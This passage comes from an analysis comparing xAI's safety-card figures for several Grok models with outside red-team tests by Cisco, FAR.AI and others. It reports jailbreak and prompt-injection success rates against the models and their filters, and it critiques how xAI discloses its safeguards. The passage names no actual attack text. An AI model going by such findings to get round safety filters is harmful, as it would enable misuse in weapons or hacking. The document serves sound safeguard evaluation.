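Timing cannot explain the high rates for newer models, but differences between the models may explain some of them. The Grok 4.1 card covers the model on the website and in the phone apps, which xAI tested with its production system prompt. Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model for developers, without a system prompt. In an undated catalogue entry, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, Microsoft reports that it found the version that answers without reasoning less safe than the other models it had evaluated and offered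 in the same way, with jailbreaks succeeding significantly more often. Microsoft requires customers to add both a safety message and its own content filter, and warns that these will probably not remove all the risks. Microsoft sells access to the model, so it has little reason to exaggerate the model's faults.

Reasoning also affected the two models differently. In Cisco's tests, Grok 4.1 Fast was much safer with reasoning turned on. In xAI's tests, turning reasoning on made Grok 4.1 slightly worse on plain requests and jailbreaks, and clearly worse on AgentHarm. Results for one model are evidently a poor guide to the other, so the Grok 4.1 card can't be used to predict how Grok 4.1 Fast should have performed in Cisco's tests.

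Grok 4.5 allows a much closer comparison. FAR.AI tested it through the API in the week of July 13, 2026, the same week as the date on xAI's card, and both used high reasoning effort. xAI reported that 0.73% of attacks succeeded. Of the 500 combinations of jailbreak techniques that FAR.AI's expert chose, 385 worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in at least one of five areas. Even if those 385 had failed on every request in the other four areas, and the remaining 115 had failed on everything, the average success rate would be

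(385 × 54) / (500 × 360) = 11.6%,

or about 16 times xAI's figure.

The same calculation for FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations, 63 of which were universal jailbreaks, gives a minimum of only 0.9%. xAI's 0.73% is therefore believable as an average over many attacks of mixed quality, but it is far too low for attacks chosen by an experienced person. An average of 0.73% could also result if one jailbreak in 137 worked on every request and the rest never worked. An attacker would need only that one, and xAI does not publish the success rate of its most effective attack.

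xAI's own documents also suggest that the choice of attacks accounts for much of the gap. Grok 4.20 answered 0% of plain requests in the refusal test but cooperated with misuse in 14% of the audit's chat scenarios. For Grok 4 the rates were 0% and 19%. The refusal test sends one message with clear criminal intent, which is the kind of request that xAI's policy most plainly tells the model to refuse. The audit applies pressure through a constructed scenario, which is closer to what a determined user would do. aiXamine found a similar contrast in Grok 4.1, which resisted nearly all the fixed jailbreaks but only 38% of the adaptive attacks.

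xAI may also have trained its models against the jailbreaks in its own tests, but the evidence is thin. It used the same set of requests for every model from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20, and it trained Grok 4.20 partly on attacks that the model had generated. The cards do not state whether xAI kept its test jailbreaks out of the training material. Grok 4.6's results would fit this suspicion, since its failure rate fell on xAI's own jailbreaks and rose on the public StrongREJECT set. They would also fit several innocent explanations, such as chance or a StrongREJECT set that was simply harder.

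Another documented difference is which acts each test treats as forbidden. According to xAI's card for Grok 4 Fast, the refusal test covers the 12 activities in xAI's safety policy, nearly all of them serious crimes. Cisco's single-turn attacks succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, none of which is on that list, so xAI would not count some of Cisco's successes as failures. But these milder subjects probably do not explain the whole gap, because Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning failed so often in the multi-turn test. The list also cannot explain FAR.AI's results, because all five areas FAR.AI tested involve weapons or computer attacks that xAI prohibits.

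Grading probably matters less. xAI does not publish the error rate of the model that grades the replies, and a lenient grader would lower its figures. But the grader would have to miss about 94% of the harmful answers to turn a true rate of 11.6% into 0.73%.

Finally, xAI may have tested Grok 4.5 with protections that FAR.AI did not encounter. xAI measured its refusals on weapons with every safeguard switched on, but states in the card only that the model "may be augmented" with filters. FAR.AI sent no protective system prompt. If the API also lacked some of the filters, xAI's rates would be for a better-protected product than the one FAR.AI attacked. The documents don't show whether it did.

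### Criticism of xAI's safeguard claims

By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology. Each relied on safeguards to stop customers from misusing its models. A critic who compared the companies' evidence concluded that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their plans and decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a complete case for safety. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards.

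The critic called xAI's claims dubious. xAI reported that it had deployed filters but did not say what they were or how well they worked. Grok 4 also answered direct questions about a chemical weapon, despite a reported answer rate of 0%. The critic acknowledged that this might be intentional if xAI's safeguards were narrow but effective.

The complaint that the filters weren't described was a little harsh. The Grok 4 card explained that they used a model to classify requests, and it mentioned the steps towards a weapon that they were meant to block. But it gave no results for the filters, so the more important complaint was justified. The critic could not yet have known that the 0% covered only English requests, which makes xAI's evidence weaker than it looked at the time.

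xAI's best answer came in the Grok 4.1 card, which reports how often the new filter let through requests for restricted knowledge. It missed 3% of direct requests in biology and 0% in chemistry. When the requests came with a prompt injection, it missed 20% and 12%. These are useful figures, and xAI deserves some credit for publishing the bad ones. They cover only single messages, and the card does not report how many harmless questions the filter blocked.

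Later cards are less informative about the filters. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI repeats that its filter stops almost all direct requests, but omits the table of results and the rates under attack. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 give more detail about refusals on weapons, including radiological and nuclear results for Grok 4.6 from the outside company Scale AI. But they report the combined effect of all the safeguards, so readers cannot separate the filters' effect from that of the model's training. The Grok 4.6 card also does not specify which products have the filters, which a developer would need to know before relying on them.

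SpaceXAI called Grok 4.7 the strongest model it had tested on refusals and jailbreak resistance, but its launch post gives no jailbreak rate. The company reported there that Grok 4.7 scored 62.4% on LatchBio's biosafety benchmark and let through 3.3% of risky hacking prompts. The hacking figure is about half of Grok 4.6's 6.9%, but it comes from a newer version of HackerBench.
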